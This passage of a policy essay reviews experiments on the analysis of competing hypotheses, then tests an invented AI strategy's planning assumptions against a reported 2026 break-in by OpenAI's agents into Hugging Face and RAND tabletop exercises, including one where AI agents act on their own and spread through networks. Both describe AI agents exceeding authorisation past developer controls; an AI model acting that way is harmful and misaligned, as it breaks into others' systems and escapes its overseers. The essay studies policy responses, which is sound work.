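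Accuracy is easier to test in an experiment. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a technique Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. They then add up only the negative ratings and favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Suppose one hypothesis has four strongly supporting items and one strongly opposing item, while another has almost no evidence either way beyond one weakly opposing item. Analysts using the technique would favor the second.

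The researchers randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had just been trained in the technique and used it, and the other worked however they liked. Every analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age and languages, with the percentage of each tribe that shared each one. Bayes' rule gave the correct probabilities, which were 46 per cent for the most likely tribe and 31, 15 and 8 per cent for the others.

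Analysts who used the technique were off by an average of 26 percentage points, and the others by 21. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the technique makes analysts more accurate. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 for analysts using the technique and 154 for the rest. Those using the technique were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this didn't improve their final answers.

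In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers describe one experiment. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using the technique took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked freely. These shares are the prior probabilities in Bayes' rule, and the technique has no step for them. Many of those using the technique also didn't follow it fully. Most counted supporting evidence, which the instructions told them to leave out.

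A defender could reply that real analysts never get exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) partly addressed this objection by using vague evidence, such as a background check that made something "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Its 227 participants had to decide whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The technique again gave no advantage in any of several tests of consistent reasoning, but the participants this time were members of the public with degrees, not professional analysts.

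Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using the technique counted two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the mistake worse. Planners could make the same mistake if two AI companies loosened thresholds because of the same faulty test, and a table with one row for each event would make it more likely.

Some simpler measures worked better. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 per cent, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Much of that came from extreme answers cancelling out, which also happens with random numbers. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random guesses. Averaging the answers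 of two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error. In an earlier study that Karvetski and Mandel cite, only 53 per cent of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and a short course in Bayesian reasoning raised this to 83 per cent.

The hypothetical government could do this with little effort. Three officials could each write down their probabilities before discussing a signpost and adjust them to add up to 100%, then average the three sets.

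None of these experiments tested indicator lists or signposts, and there is no comparable trial of assumption-based planning. Since nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, Dewar and colleagues proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful, and by that standard they called it a success in the Army. But the analysis of competing hypotheses would also meet that standard, because agencies in two countries teach it and an American government manual calls it highly effective without citing evidence.

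In one disappointing application, Dewar and colleagues tried their method on an Army list of every modernisation project worth considering if money were unlimited. They found only very general assumptions, because nobody had yet had to give up any projects. The method would probably fail in the same way on an AI strategy that promises to support innovation, safety and international leadership all at once.

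### Would a serious incident produce a law?

The fifth assumption in the invented strategy is that a serious incident would produce political action. Its planners can learn from what happened in the United States after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

They would see plenty of activity. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 25 September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the US government announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and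 a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, then confirmed that it was investigating the leading AI companies.

None of this put a new legal duty on a developer. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. The dialogue with China is an agreement to talk. A Senate inquiry can embarrass a company and may lead to a bill, but it makes no rules itself. The trade commission has legal powers, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the incident can't have caused it. The binding American rules on frontier developers, in California and New York,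 date from 2025.

Other governments did no more after the break-in. On 7 September the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive one. The main change to European AI law that summer postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and took effect on 27 July. Officials had prepared the postponement long before the break-in, so it isn't evidence of how Europe reacts to incidents, although nobody stopped it in response.

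The planners might have started with a 30 per cent chance that the fifth assumption was failing. Months without a bill were quite likely either way, because the break-in killed nobody and legislatures are slow. Suppose the probability was 0.9 if the assumption was failing and 0.6 if it was holding. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the chance of failure rises only to about 39 per cent. But the episode does expose a fault in the assumption's wording, since several events within three months satisfied "political action" while the law stayed the same. The strategy needs parliament to pass something binding by a set date, and the planners should write that into the assumption.

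### What officials do in simulations

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* are a second source of evidence on how officials might respond. RAND researchers have run hundreds of these simulated crises. In a typical two-hour exercise, ten to sixteen people play members of the US National Security Council. They hear about an emergency and recommend a response to the president, then do so again after the situation has changed.

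*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario with 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former officials. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. A week later they learn that AI agents are acting on their own and spreading through computer networks around the world.

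The players' response depended on who was responsible for the attack. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for war in the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was an out-of-control AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. They couldn't do both, so they spent much of their effort trying to identify the attacker, which nobody could do yet. In the real break-in, even OpenAI, which had the records, took four days after the disclosure to suspect its own agents, and a government without those records would presumably have taken longer.

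The players did find some steps that made sense whoever had attacked, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of vital services. They also wanted things they couldn't create during a crisis, including a detailed response plan and a private channel to Beijing about runaway AI. The channel the two governments announced in September 2026 sounds like a start on the private channel the players wanted.

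*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding to it.

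Their government had also funded and praised the company that made the model, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. The players had to rely on the company's own account of the risks, much as the invented government's ministers rely on the developers' frameworks.

Prior beliefs mattered in the exercises, as they did in Israel in 1973. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players were told that China had begun a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted to race. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players' sense of how much time they had also depended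 on what they meant by AGI. The same announcement therefore supported opposite policies, and a signpost that said only "a company claims to have AGI" would not have shown which policy to choose.

The largest set of exercises, ten with 119 participants, used a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, but that they disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it.

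These exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of what they would do. Many of the players were researchers, RAND chose the scenarios, and players could recommend a drastic shutdown without having to answer to voters or companies. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents, which is close to the government's fifth assumption. That expectation was their reason for running the exercises, which didn't test it.

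They do suggest how the government could make the assumption safer to rely on. It could define a serious incident now, for example as an AI agent entering an organisation's systems without authorisation after the developer's own controls had failed to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified. After such an incident, the minister would have 30 days to introduce the bill that officials had already drafted, or explain to parliament why not. Parliament could still reject the bill, but ministers wouldn't have to begin by arguing about whether anything serious had happened.
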